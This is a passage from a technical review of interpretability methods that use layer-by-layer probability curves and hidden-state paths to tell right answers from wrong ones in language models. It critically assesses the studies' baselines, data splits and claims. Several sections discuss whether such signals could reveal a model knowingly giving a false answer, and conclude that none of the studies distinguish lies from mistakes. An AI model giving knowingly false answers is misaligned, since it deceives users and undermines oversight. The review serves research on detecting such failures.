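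In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) replicated the decline on newer models, including Llama 3 8B, and built a safeguard based on it. Their system exits early if it finds a confident prediction, and otherwise answers without the supplied examples. They had to forbid exits in the first half of the layers, where models were often overconfident in wrong answers.

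### Amplifying or damping late changes

Factual recall can also follow the opposite course, with the correct answer gaining ground late. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, examined LLaMA-7B as it named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. For function words and words copied from the question, the prediction barely changed after the middle layers. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", it was still changing in the last few. Chuang and colleagues take this as a sign that the late layers may be adding factual knowledge, and their method, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability has grown:

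score(v) = ln(p_N(v) / p_M(v))

Here N is the last layer and M is an earlier one. For each token, DoLa chooses as M the candidate layer whose distribution differs most from the final distribution, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability. Without that rule, a token could get the highest score by rising from one in a billion to one in a million. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities.

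Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is plausible at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the later ones. In an example with invented numbers, the probability of "Seattle" stays at 0.5 while that of "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.3. Ordinary decoding would choose "Seattle", but DoLa chooses "Olympia" because it scores ln 6, or about 1.79, while "Seattle" scores 0.

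The same rule reinforces the error when the late layers override a true answer. If the probability of "Canberra" falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while that of "Sydney" rises from 0.2 to 0.6, their scores are −1.10 and 1.10, so DoLa makes the false answer even more probable. DoLa helped the original LLaMA models on most tests of truthfulness, but Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Leap* that with newer models it did worse than ordinary decoding on several benchmarks.

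Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, try to damp late changes instead. Their method, DeLask, compares successive changes in the logit-lens prediction:

Δₗ = pₗ − pₗ₋₁  and  cₗ = cos(Δₗ, Δₗ₋₁)

A cosine near −1 means that a layer reverses the change made by the previous one. In the second half of the model, excluding the final layer, DeLask flags any layer whose cosine falls below a threshold and blends its hidden state with the one before:

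hₗ ← αhₗ + (1 − α)hₗ₋₁, with α = σ(βcₗ)

Li and colleagues got their best results with a threshold of −0.15 and β = 0.01. With such a small β, α stays between 0.497 and 0.5 for every flagged layer. DeLask therefore cuts the layer's displacement roughly in half, whether the reversal is slight or complete.

The gains are small. On LLaMA3-8B, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 41.7% on the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA and from 54.9% to 55.4% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The TruthfulQA gain may be overstated, since it comes from the best of five reported thresholds, and the other four raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.2 points.

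Li and colleagues chose reversals as their signal because removing layers with negative cosines tended to improve accuracy. The final layer was an exception because the output head depends on it. This evidence concerns a layer's average effect, so it doesn't show that a reversal marks an individual answer as false. The cosine also doesn't show whether the second change moves toward the true answer or away from it. Suppose that "Canberra" and "Sydney" share all the probability. The cosine is −1 if "Canberra" goes from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.4, and it is also −1 if "Canberra" goes from 0.7 to 0.4 to 0.6, when the second change restores the true answer.

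### Why a true answer can fade

Either lying or imitation could produce the decline that Halawi and colleagues observed. Their prompts contained false examples but no instruction to deceive, and some of the attention heads responsible for the decline copied labels. The researchers suspected that the models knew the right answers, but they did not restrict the test to items that each model reliably classified correctly when asked plainly, so many of the errors may not count as knowing falsehoods.

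Correct predictions can also fade in later layers when all the labels in the prompt are correct. In that setting, stopping at the layer where the two accuracy curves split still improved results on most datasets. These were classification tasks, but losing the correct answer to a factual question in a similar way would be a failed recall.

In other cases, the true answer leads in the middle layers only because it is the model's default guess. When Gupta and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B film reviews to classify, "positive" was on average the higher-ranked option until the last layer. If the model then calls a favourable review negative, the curve shows the true answer leading and then falling behind, much as it would for a lie. The curve can look the same when the model correctly calls an unfavourable review negative, but in that case the answer that falls behind is the false one.

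An early lead for the true answer is therefore not enough to identify a lie. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing the prompt. If the true answer no longer fades when they remove false examples from the prompt, the model was probably imitating those examples. If it fades under only some neutral wordings, failed recall is more likely. Testing items with the opposite correct answer can reveal a default guess. To show that an instruction to lie caused the fading, researchers would need to ask the same question with and without that instruction, and check that a harmless instruction of the same length leaves the true answer in place.

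## Do probability curves separate right answers from wrong ones?

Curves for different questions can differ for reasons unrelated to error, so a fair comparison of right and wrong answers should keep the fact fixed. Jiang and colleagues did this by asking Llama-2-7B-chat for the same fact in up to four wordings. They wrote more than 30,000 prompts about facts such as a person's profession or a country's capital, each ending just before the answer. They then looked for facts that the model got right under one wording and wrong under another, which means that its errors on these facts were failures of recall.

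### One fact, three curves

For each such pair of wordings, Jiang and colleagues traced three probability curves through the layers. The successful-recall curve tracks the first token of the correct answer under the wording that works. The failed-recall curve tracks the same token under the wording that fails, and the hallucinated-recall curve tracks the first token of the wrong answer the model gave instead.

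The table shows how often each token ranked high under the logit lens. For each type of fact, the researchers looked at the layers before the output and chose the one where the token ranked high most often. They then averaged these frequencies over the types.

| Curve | Ranked first | Ranked in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Successful recall | 78% | 93% |
| Failed recall | 31% | 57% |
| Hallucinated recall | 68% | 93% |

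The correct token may have led at some point in more than 31% of prompts, because individual prompts can peak at other layers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of these errors happen because the model never retrieves the fact. That conclusion fits the 31% better than the 57%, because the 57% suggests that partial retrieval is common.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026) arrive at a similar figure with a stricter test in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They counted the correct answer as readable if its first token reached a higher probability in the middle layers than any of up to eight other answers to the same type of question. With the logit lens, 23% to 42% of errors passed this test in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two trained readouts gave broadly similar rates but often picked out different errors, and only 10% to 16% of errors passed with all three methods. It is therefore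 easier to estimate how many errors have a readable correct answer than to identify which ones do.

The curves also differed in timing, much as they did for the question about Isaac Barrow's field. Under the tuned lens, correct answers started near zero probability and mostly became visible around layer 20 of 32, while wrong answers were often visible earlier. Under the logit lens, wrong answers became visible only in the last two layers.

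Some failed-recall curves rose and then fell, much like the accuracy curves that Halawi and colleagues obtained with false examples in the prompt. The causes seem to differ. Halawi and colleagues traced much of the decline to late attention heads, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that late feed-forward blocks pushed the correct token down and the wrong one up. Ruscio and Thompson's results fit Jiang and colleagues' account. Copying the late feed-forward outputs from a successful wording into a failing one restored the correct first token in 50% to 90% of cases, compared with at most 10% when the outputs came from a different fact. Copying late attention outputs helped less consistently. Apparently more than one mechanism can produce a rise and fall, so the curve's shape isn't enough to tell which one is responsible.

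### How good is the 88% classifier?

Jiang and colleagues then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Its input was the probability of the language model's own output token after every layer, so it can be used without knowing the correct answer. The table gives its accuracy on held-out curves.

| Curve used | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-13B-chat | OPT-6.7B | Pythia-6.9B |
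|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.839 | 0.849 | 0.856 | 0.824 |
| Tuned lens | 0.854 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.764 |
| Both | 0.879 | 0.878 | 0.865 | 0.822 |

These figures are accuracies, not AUROCs, and have no baseline for comparison. If 70% of the answers in the test set were wrong, a classifier that always predicted "wrong" would score 0.70.

The training and test data are also not separated well enough. Jiang and colleagues shuffled all the curves and held out 20%, without keeping the wordings of one fact together. If all four wordings of a fact are in the data, a test curve has a 99% chance of having at least one of the other three in the training set (1 − 0.2³). This overlap may have a limited effect, because wordings of the same fact often have different labels here. But the classifier could still learn that certain types of fact, or certain templates, tend to produce errors. In *The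 Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) split a similar dataset by subject because questions about the same subject are near copies of each other.

A more basic gap is that Jiang and colleagues report no classifier trained only on the last layer's probability. They observe that wrong answers often don't reach a high probability at that layer. A threshold on that probability might therefore achieve much of the 88%, in which case the rest of the curve would add little.

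Another doubt arises because many of the errors were non-answers. Of about 200 errors that the researchers sorted by hand, 109 named a wrong entity, 57 gave irrelevant information and 38 expressed uncertainty. Replies of the last two kinds often begin with common words, as in "not clear from the provided biographical information". Gupta and colleagues found in Pythia that tuned-lens readings tend to favour common words in the early layers. Wrong answers may therefore appear early partly because non-answers begin with such words, and the classifier may have learned to tell names from words like "not". Repeating the test with only the errors that name a wrong entity would settle this.

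### Evidence that wrong answers rise in the same way

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, found much less difference between the curves. They gave five models multiple-choice questions from eleven datasets and used the tuned lens to follow the probability of the letter each model finally chose. On average, the curves for right and wrong choices jumped at the same layers, though the curve for wrong choices stayed lower after the jump.

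They also measured the final crossing, the layer from which the chosen letter keeps the lead. It tended to come slightly later for wrong choices, the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues saw with the tuned lens. The correlation between being wrong and a later final crossing was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and test, but below 0.3 in most of them and never above 0.49.

The multiple-choice format may explain part of the disagreement. The model has to match a letter such as "B" to an option before it can use the letter as an answer, so the probabilities of right and wrong letters may both rise only after that step. Averaging could also hide differences between individual curves. Still, a classifier that relies on the probability of wrong answers rising early or gradually would probably do badly on this kind of test.

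Rana's results extend the point to open questions. Rana asked four models 2,256 factual questions with recurring answers. For each answer, Rana computed a centroid by averaging the hidden states of all training questions to which a model gave that answer, right or wrong. At each layer, Rana checked how often the hidden state of a new question lay closest to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15 and later peaked at 94%. The model answered only 63% of the plain questions correctly, so most of its wrong answers must also have had hidden states closest to their own centroids.

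Rana excluded replies that hedged or refused, while Jiang and colleagues counted uncertain replies as errors. When a model commits to a wrong country or city, its hidden state apparently moves towards that answer much as it would towards a correct one. The hypothesis predicts this for honest mistakes, although Rana's wrong answers probably include confabulations too.

Entropy curves separate right and wrong answers better. In *TriLens*, Yang and colleagues tested three models on four benchmarks, keeping related examples on the same side of the train-test split. A linear classifier given the residual stream's entropy after every layer reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.87. Adding the entropy curves for the attention and feed-forward outputs raised this to between 0.78 and 0.93. However, the benchmarks were teacher-forced, so the curves show how a model responds to false answers supplied to it. False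 answers that the model generates itself may not produce the same pattern.

### CHAIR reduces the curve to six numbers

Sun (2025), in *CHAIR*, asks more directly whether the shape of a curve helps. In the version revised in November 2026, the method scores each candidate answer to a question after every layer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

sₗ(a) = Σⱼ ln pₗ(aⱼ), with pₗ = softmax(W · hₗ)

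Here aⱼ is the answer's j-th token, and pₗ is the model's prediction for that position, read from layer l. Sun summarises the resulting curve in six features and passes them to a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the answer is true. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the model's answer.

Suppose an invented answer has scores of −40, −38, −34, −26 and −12 after five layers, and a score of −10 in the model's output. The last two scores differ because the output includes the final rescaling step, which the formula above leaves out.

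| Feature | Calculation | Value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | score in the actual output | −10 | 0.40 |
| Mean | −150/5 | −30 | 0.80 |
| Maximum | highest score on the curve | −12 | 0.44 |
| Minimum | lowest score on the curve | −40 | 1 |
| Spread | √(520/5), the standard deviation | 10.2 | 0 |
| Slope | 68/10, from the best-fitting straight line | 6.8 | 0.07 |

The slope is 68 divided by 10. The numerator is the sum of each score's deviation from the mean times its layer's distance from the middle layer (20 + 8 + 0 + 4 + 36), and the denominator is the sum of the squared distances (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4). For the last column, we subtract each value from the largest of the six and divide by the gap between the largest and the smallest.

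This rescaling makes two of the features constant. Log-probabilities are never positive, and over four or more layers the slope can't exceed the spread, so the spread is always the largest of the six values and becomes 0. The minimum becomes 1 unless the answer scores lower in the actual output than anywhere on the curve. These two features affect the result only by stretching or compressing the other four, so the classifier learns from less of the curve's shape than you would expect from the list.

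Sun tested CHAIR on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The MC1 score is the share of questions on which the best true answer outranks every false one. CHAIR raised this score from 0.41 to 0.51 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.48 to 0.53 with Mistral-7B-Instruct. DoLa, which contrasts the last layer with an earlier one, scored 0.38 with both models.

The classifiers' performance depends on the number of training questions. In 50 random draws for each training size, some classifiers trained on only a few questions did much worse than the baseline. With 15 or more questions, the median gain was about 0.06, and at least three quarters of the draws showed an improvement.

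On MMLU, accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.48 for Llama and from 0.59 to 0.60 for Mistral. With one worked example in the prompt, neither model improved. Elsewhere in the paper, Sun reports a gain of 0.11 for Llama on MMLU without an example and does not explain the difference.

### Is the slope an effect of length?

Adding up log-probabilities penalises long answers. Suppose a false answer has 4 tokens with an average log-probability of −2, and a true one has 12 tokens with an average of −1. The totals are −8 and −12, so the false answer gets the higher ordinary score even though its tokens have a lower log-probability on average.

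Length also affects the slope. If two answers have identical curves per token and one is three times as long, the longer answer's total score climbs three times as steeply. Sun responds with an example question that has three false answers of 4, 8 and 10 tokens and three true answers of 9, 11 and 13. In the last layers, the true answers rose about twice as fast in total and about 1.5 times as fast per token. Length therefore doesn't explain the whole difference in that example, but it is one question out of 817, and Sun chose it as the clearest case.

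The rescaling helps here because multiplying a whole curve by three leaves the rescaled features unchanged, but it also creates a different problem for the interpretation. Sun notes that the curves are flat in the lower layers and that their level there depends mainly on the number of tokens, because a nearly uniform prediction gives every token about the same log-probability. For Llama 3, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, that is roughly −11.8 per token, so the two invented answers would start near −47 and −141.

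Dividing by a range that begins at this level is therefore nearly the same as dividing by length. If we ignore the spread, the rescaled last values are 8/47 = 0.17 and 12/141 = 0.09. Smaller is better, so the true answer now ranks first. A classifier that used only the last value would pick it, even with no information about how the curve rose.

Some of CHAIR's gain over the baseline could come from correcting for length. That correction could also explain Sun's best evidence for a general signal. A classifier trained on MMLU, where every candidate is a single letter, raised Llama's MC1 score on TruthfulQA by 0.09, almost as much as one trained on TruthfulQA itself. Training on single letters cannot have taught the classifier to favour long answers, but the rescaling would correct for length whatever the training data. The comparison lacks a baseline that ranks answers by average log-probability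 per token. If that baseline also reached 0.51, the shape of the curve would have contributed nothing.

### What the missing normalisation does

Leaving out the final normalisation, which rescales the hidden state, can also create a slope. Suppose the logit of one token is 1 higher than that of its only competitor, which gives it a probability of 0.73. If the hidden state grows to four times its length without changing direction, the gap becomes 4, the token's probability rises to 0.98, and the competitor's log-probability falls from −1.31 to −4.02. Normalisation would remove the change in length, so both curves would be flat.

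Hidden states get longer across layers, but at any given layer their lengths vary little between inputs. Growth alone is therefore unlikely to make the probabilities of true answers rise faster than those of false ones. It could still exaggerate an existing difference and make the curves appear to separate closer to the end of the model, where the hidden states are longest.

A small mistake in this step can matter. Ruscio and Thompson found that an earlier version of their study had normalised the last hidden state twice, because common software returns that state already normalised. The doubly normalised states gave the model's real top token in only 16% to 88% of test cases, depending on the model. Correcting the error raised this to between 96% and 100%.

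*TRACE* (2026) builds similar curves for candidate answers but applies the final normalisation at every layer and adjusts for the number of tokens. Recomputing Sun's features on curves built this way would show how useful the slope remains.

### Keeping the direction of change

The curves discussed so far reduce each layer to one number per token or per answer. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Tracing Logit Trajectories Across Layer Depth*, argue that such reductions can hide patterns visible in the full set of logits. Their method, Logit-Trajectory, keeps the change in logits from one layer to the next as a vector and combines these vectors over a whole dataset. It can measure, for example, how coherent the changes are and how far they rotate between layers.

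Suppose a layer changes the logits of "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" by (2, −2, 0) for one prompt and by (−2, 2, 0) for another. Both vectors have a length of 2.8, so a curve that records only length, such as velocity, has the same value for both prompts. Averaging the vectors gives zero, which shows that the changes have no common direction. Rotation adds information about whether successive layers change the logits in the same direction. For example, two successive changes of (2, 0, 0) both favor Canberra, whereas (2, 0, 0) followed by (0, 2, 0) favors Canberra and then Sydney.

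Logit vectors can change even when the probabilities don't. For example, adding 5 to each of three logits moves the vector 8.7 units but leaves the probabilities the same. Researchers should therefore subtract the average change across the logits from each logit's change before comparing lengths or angles.

Jung and Jung report consistent patterns across six languages and five tasks that divergence and similarity measures often obscured. Their case study is safety classification, not truthfulness, and an average over a dataset can't score a single answer. Their argument therefore supports looking at more than one number per layer better than it supports any particular detector of false statements.

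### Mistaken or dishonest?

Some of these measurements can separate types of error. Rana divided wrong answers into near misses, where the model picks the right answer when shown four options, and gaps, where it doesn't. At the layer where the model's answer became readable, the correct answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest for near misses, and fourth to eighth nearest for gaps. This rank separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.82. The correct answer's rank in the final output did about as well, at 0.77 to 0.82, so the middle layer had no clear advantage. Both ranks require knowing the correct answer. The model's confidence in its reply can be measured without knowing it, but reached only 0.49 to 0.66.

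Even this division does not identify deception. A near miss shows that the model can recognise the truth, but not that it withheld it. Jiang and colleagues studied failed recalls along with uncertain and irrelevant replies; Kim, Yoo and Oh studied any wrong choice of letter; and Sun studied false answers taken from a benchmark. None of these studies gave the model an instruction or an incentive to mislead, so their classifiers and comparisons separate right answers from wrong ones without distinguishing mistakes from lies. A high error score for "Sydney" would not show whether the model had failed to retrieve "Canberra" or had retrieved it and given a different answer. A lie produced with high confidence might even get a low error score if its curve rose as steeply as a correct answer's.

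## Do the paths of hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones?

The paths of hidden states often separate right answers from wrong ones, but how well they do so depends heavily on which examples a classifier learns from, and simple descriptions of a path's shape are unreliable. A path has thousands of numbers per layer, whereas a probability curve has one, so the path could contain differences that no lens shows. Studies of these paths, like those of probability curves, test for correctness, not honesty.

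### Speed and bending

Before training a classifier, Damirchi and colleagues gave models questions with several prewritten answers. They computed simple measures for each answer, such as velocity, acceleration and curvature, and looked for rules that would use them to pick out the correct one. They chose the rules knowing the correct answers, which should inflate the results. Velocity did best on Llama-3.1-8B, but no measure consistently matched the model's own accuracy across four benchmarks. The results were even less consistent on Qwen2.5-14B.

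Part of the trouble may be that a path's shape depends on the kind of question. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) ran 150 short prompts through three small models and measured the average angle between successive displacements. It was 0.71 to 0.83 radians (about 41° to 48°) for reasoning and analogies, but only 0.27 to 0.31 radians (15° to 18°) for variations in wording such as "cat" and "a cat". They didn't label any answers as right or wrong, but if a test set mixes easy and hard questions, a detector based on curvature could score well just by identifying the hard ones, where models make more mistakes.

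### Truth as a Trajectory

Damirchi and colleagues' main method, Truth as a Trajectory, keeps the direction of each displacement as well as its length. The language model reads a question followed by one candidate answer, and the method collects the displacement at every layer for every token. It then puts the displacements in a single sequence, with all layers of the first token followed by all layers of the second, and so on. A 50-token text and a 32-layer model produce a sequence of 1,600 vectors.

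A small neural network called a long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes these vectors one at a time, in order, and keeps a running memory. A final linear step turns the memory into a probability that the answer is correct. Damirchi and colleagues compare the results with the model's own multiple-choice accuracy, so the method presumably selects the candidate answer with the highest probability.

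The network was trained on one dataset and tested on eight others. The table gives the average accuracy on those eight, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B. ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy contain science questions, and OpenBookQA adds a relevant fact to each question.

| Input to the classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at middle layer, last token (linear probe) | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
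| Displacements at one layer, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
| Displacements at all layers, last token | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
| All displacements, order discarded | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| All displacements, in order | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| All hidden states, in order | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

The full method beat the linear probe with all eight training sets, but the choice of training set mattered more than the choice of method. After training on BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, the full method averaged only 53.0% accuracy on the other datasets, against 50.6% for the probe. With the three training sets in the table, its average over all nine datasets was above the 75.7% that Llama itself reached with worked examples in its prompt. With the other five, the average was below that figure, although Damirchi and colleagues report that their method consistently beats the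 language model.

Much of the advantage over the probe comes from two datasets, BoolQ and StoryCloze (a test of choosing the right ending for a short story). A network trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, while one trained on BoolQ scored only 85.1%. This odd result needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. Leaving out BoolQ reduces the lead over the probe from 8.8 percentage points to 4.2, and leaving out StoryCloze as well reduces it to 2.1. On the remaining datasets, the full method still scores higher than the probe with five of the eight training sets, but the probe scores higher when both are trained on ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA or CosmosQA.

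The results for Qwen2.5-14B are more convincing. There the method averaged 83% to 86% on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 66% to 75% for the probe, and its lead did not depend on StoryCloze. For example, a network trained on ARC-Easy scored 85.1% on ARC-Challenge, 9 points more than the probe.

### Depth, tokens and order

The classifiers in the table differ in size and in the tokens they receive, as well as in the number of layers. The linear probe has about 4,100 adjustable weights and receives one vector, while the LSTM has 4.76 million and receives every token. The last-token version of the LSTM is therefore the best test of depth alone. It scored 3.2 points higher than the probe after training on ARC-Challenge and 5.1 points higher after training on ARC-Easy. Adding the other tokens raised the score by another 5.6 points with ARC-Challenge training but only 0.3 with ARC-Easy.

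An LSTM given one layer's displacements for all tokens did no better than the linear probe, so a more flexible classifier doesn't explain these gains by itself. The comparison is imperfect because a single displacement contains less information than the hidden state the probe receives.

Choosing a better layer from the upper half of the model doesn't close the gap between the probe and the full method. In an appendix, Damirchi and colleagues trained probes on each of the top sixteen layers, starting from the middle one. The best layer raised the probe's average over all nine datasets by 0.9 to 2.1 points, which still left it 4 to 9 points behind. They did not test the lower half, and all of these probes used only the last token.

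The test of order doesn't settle whether the classifier uses the shape of the path. The version that discards order runs each displacement separately through the same small network, then averages the outputs and classifies the average. It scored 3.6 to 6.1 points lower, a drop that Damirchi and colleagues attribute to losing the sequence. But this version also removes information about which layer or token each displacement came from. A large step may mean something different at layer 5 than at layer 30, and a classifier could use that difference without following the path from one layer to the next. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could shuffle the layers in the same way for every input and retrain the LSTM. Each layer would still have a fixed place in the sequence, but it would no longer sit beside its original neighbours. If accuracy barely fell, the classifier would not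 need the shape of the path.

### Are displacements better than hidden states?

Damirchi and colleagues argue that subtracting one hidden state from the next removes material that stays constant through the layers, such as the identity of a word. A classifier trained on these differences, called displacements, should then be less likely to learn which words go with correct answers. The evidence is mixed. Classifiers using hidden states did 4.3 points better after training on ARC-Challenge and slightly better after ARC-Easy, but those using displacements did 7.0 points better after OpenBookQA. In toxicity tests, displacements transferred better to an unfamiliar dataset in three of four models, by 0.4 to 2.2 points, and worse in the fourth.

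Hidden states and displacements contain nearly the same information in principle, since a hidden state is the starting vector plus all the displacements up to that layer. A network that can add could recover the hidden states from the displacements, except for the starting vector, and one that can subtract could recover the displacements from the hidden states. Displacements may make some patterns easier to learn, but they cannot guarantee that a classifier ignores the wording. Damirchi and colleagues changed the preprint's "geometric invariants" to "structural patterns" in the abstract of the version that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, and the weaker phrase fits these results better.

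As in the TriLens tests, the false answers came from the benchmarks, not from the model. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia might process that answer much as it would a correct one, so honest mistakes could be harder to detect than these accuracies suggest. Damirchi and colleagues leave reasoning generated by the model itself to future work.

### Scoring a path without training a classifier

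In *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested seven models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on their own answers. The models worked through questions step by step, and an answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the reference answer.

Their method, Chain-of-Embedding, averages the hidden states of all tokens in the response at each layer, which gives one path per response. It then measures two things at every step from hₗ to hₗ₊₁:

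Mₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖  and  Aₗ = the angle between hₗ and hₗ₊₁

Mₗ is the velocity. Aₗ compares successive hidden states as seen from the origin, so it is not the turning angle, which compares successive displacements.

The first version of the score, CoE-R, divides each quantity by its value for the whole journey from the input state h₀ to the output state h_L, subtracts the second from the first, and averages over the L steps:

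CoE-R = (1/L) Σ (Mₗ/M(h₀, h_L) − Aₗ/A(h₀, h_L))

The first term measures how much longer the path is than a straight line between its ends. Suppose a path runs from (1, 0) through (2, 2) to (0, 3). Each step has length 2.24 and the straight line has length 3.16, so the average ratio of step to line is 0.71. Seen from the origin, each step covers 45° of the total 90°, so the average angle ratio is 0.5. Subtracting this from 0.71 gives a score of 0.21. If the middle point moves out to (4, 4), the angles stay the same but the steps grow to 5 and 4.12, and the score rises to 0.94. A higher score is supposed to mean that the answer is more likely to be correct.

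The second version, CoE-C, treats every step as an arrow of length Mₗ pointing in the direction Aₗ, averages the arrows and takes the length of the result:

CoE-C = |(1/L) Σ Mₗ exp(iAₗ)|

Larger angles don't generally lower CoE-C, although Wang and colleagues argue that they do. Adding 10° to every angle rotates all the arrows together and leaves the score unchanged. The score falls when the angles become more uneven, and otherwise it mostly measures the size of the steps. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, its AUROC was within 0.02 of the magnitude term's in every domain.

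The next table compares AUROCs averaged over the seven models. The last column shows the best of ten other methods that need no labelled training data, such as the entropy of the output.

| Domain | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Factual knowledge | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

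This is a real improvement over the alternatives, and the computation takes about a millisecond per response. But CoE-C would still be weak at detecting wrong answers. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers, it would also accept 73% of the wrong ones in mathematics and 84% to 88% in the other domains.

The score needs no labels to run, but Wang and colleagues used labels to decide whether high values should indicate right or wrong answers. They compared correct and incorrect answers by Qwen2-7B on four datasets and found that the paths for correct answers took longer detours with smaller relative angles. They built the score on that pattern and included the same four datasets in its tests. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.38, so it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not, and a user without labels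 would have no way of noticing.

Where the pattern does hold, it transfers better than some trained classifiers. Using Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues compared CoE-C with ITI, a classifier trained on the hidden states of labelled TruthfulQA answers. ITI had an AUROC of 0.83 on TruthfulQA but only 0.46 to 0.48 on mathematics and theorem questions. CoE-C had 0.75 on TruthfulQA and 0.60 to 0.75 on the rest. The comparison favours ITI on TruthfulQA, since it was trained on those questions, but puts it at a disadvantage elsewhere because it was designed for factual errors.

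Wang and colleagues describe correct paths as more convoluted, whereas Damirchi and colleagues illustrate correct answers with smoother paths. Both can be right, because a path can take a long detour without sharp turns, as a wide arc does. Their methods also differ. Wang and colleagues averaged over the tokens of long solutions, while Damirchi and colleagues plotted a projection chosen to separate prewritten answers. Response length could affect the averaged paths. The more tokens go into an average, the more their individual differences cancel out, which changes both the steps between layers and the distance between the path's ends. If wrong solutions tend to be longer than right ones, part of the difference between their paths may come from length. Comparing right and wrong solutions with the same number of tokens would test this.

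### One number for each update

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, reduce each layer's displacement to a number with a more specific meaning. They want to know whether an update mainly brings in information from other tokens, which is the job of the attention block, or adds knowledge stored in the feed-forward block. For one token at one layer, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the dot product of the token's displacement with the hidden state of every token in the context, divide by the length of the token's own hidden state, and turn the results into a distribution with a softmax. This shows which tokens' hidden states the update points towards.
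2. Average the attention scores over all heads and turn them into a distribution as well. This shows which tokens the attention block drew on.
3. Keep the 20 tokens with the most attention and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions.

The result is the ICR (information contribution to the residual stream) score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose attention is spread over three tokens as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the update points towards them in the same proportions, the score is 0. If the proportions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the score is 0.37. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as an update driven by attention and a high score as one driven by the feed-forward block. Their interpretation of high scores is less secure, because an attention block can also change the information it copies, so that the update no longer points towards the tokens it came from.

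Averaging over the tokens of an answer leaves one score per layer, so the scores form a depth trajectory in the strict sense. In Qwen2.5-7B, the curve starts low, peaks around layers 10 to 15 and falls after layer 20. Its shape is nearly the same on four question-answering datasets. A neural network with fewer than 16,000 weights uses these scores to estimate whether the answer is a hallucination.

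This detector, the ICR Probe, achieved AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84 on the four datasets with three models. It beat all five alternatives in ten of the twelve pairings of model and dataset, and in the other two it came second to SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the hidden states of selected layers. Zhang and colleagues describe the answers as generated but say that the labels come from annotated hallucination datasets, and they don't make clear whether each model was tested on its own answers. In either case, the labels don't distinguish confabulations from other errors.

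Using the whole curve instead of its best point improved detection slightly in two models and substantially in a third. On the HaluEval benchmark with Qwen2.5, the raw score at layer 11 had an AUROC of 0.77, and the classifier with all layers had 0.80. The AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.76 for Llama-3 and from 0.73 to 0.84 for Gemma-2, assuming that the single-layer results for these two models also come from HaluEval. Some of the gain may come from the classifier rather than the added layers, because a trained network can flag both very high and very low scores, while ranking by the raw score can't.

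Zhang and colleagues ran two further tests on Gemma-2. In the first, they removed the early, middle or deep layers in turn. Removing the middle third lowered the AUROC most on three datasets, but on HaluEval the deep layers mattered more, and removing them lowered it from 0.84 to 0.73. In the second, they replaced the attention distribution with a uniform one, so that the score measured only how evenly the update pointed towards the tokens. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.06. Most of the signal therefore doesn't depend on comparing the update with attention, which weakens the case that the detector works by distinguishing stored knowledge from context.

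The probes transferred unevenly across datasets. With Qwen2.5, probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.78 on the others. With Llama-3, probes trained on SQuAD (reading comprehension) and HotpotQA (multi-step questions) had AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.59 on TriviaQA (trivia), not much better than guessing. So the small deviations that mark an error can differ between datasets even when the curve's average shape is nearly the same.

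Averaging over tokens probably also weakens the signal. In one example, the model gave the area of a business district as 18.5 hectares instead of 100. When Zhang and colleagues applied the probe to individual tokens, it assigned "hectares" a 0.04 probability of being correct. In another wrong answer, it assigned "The" a probability of 0.98. A long answer with one wrong name would consist mostly of tokens like "The".

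### When training creates the separation

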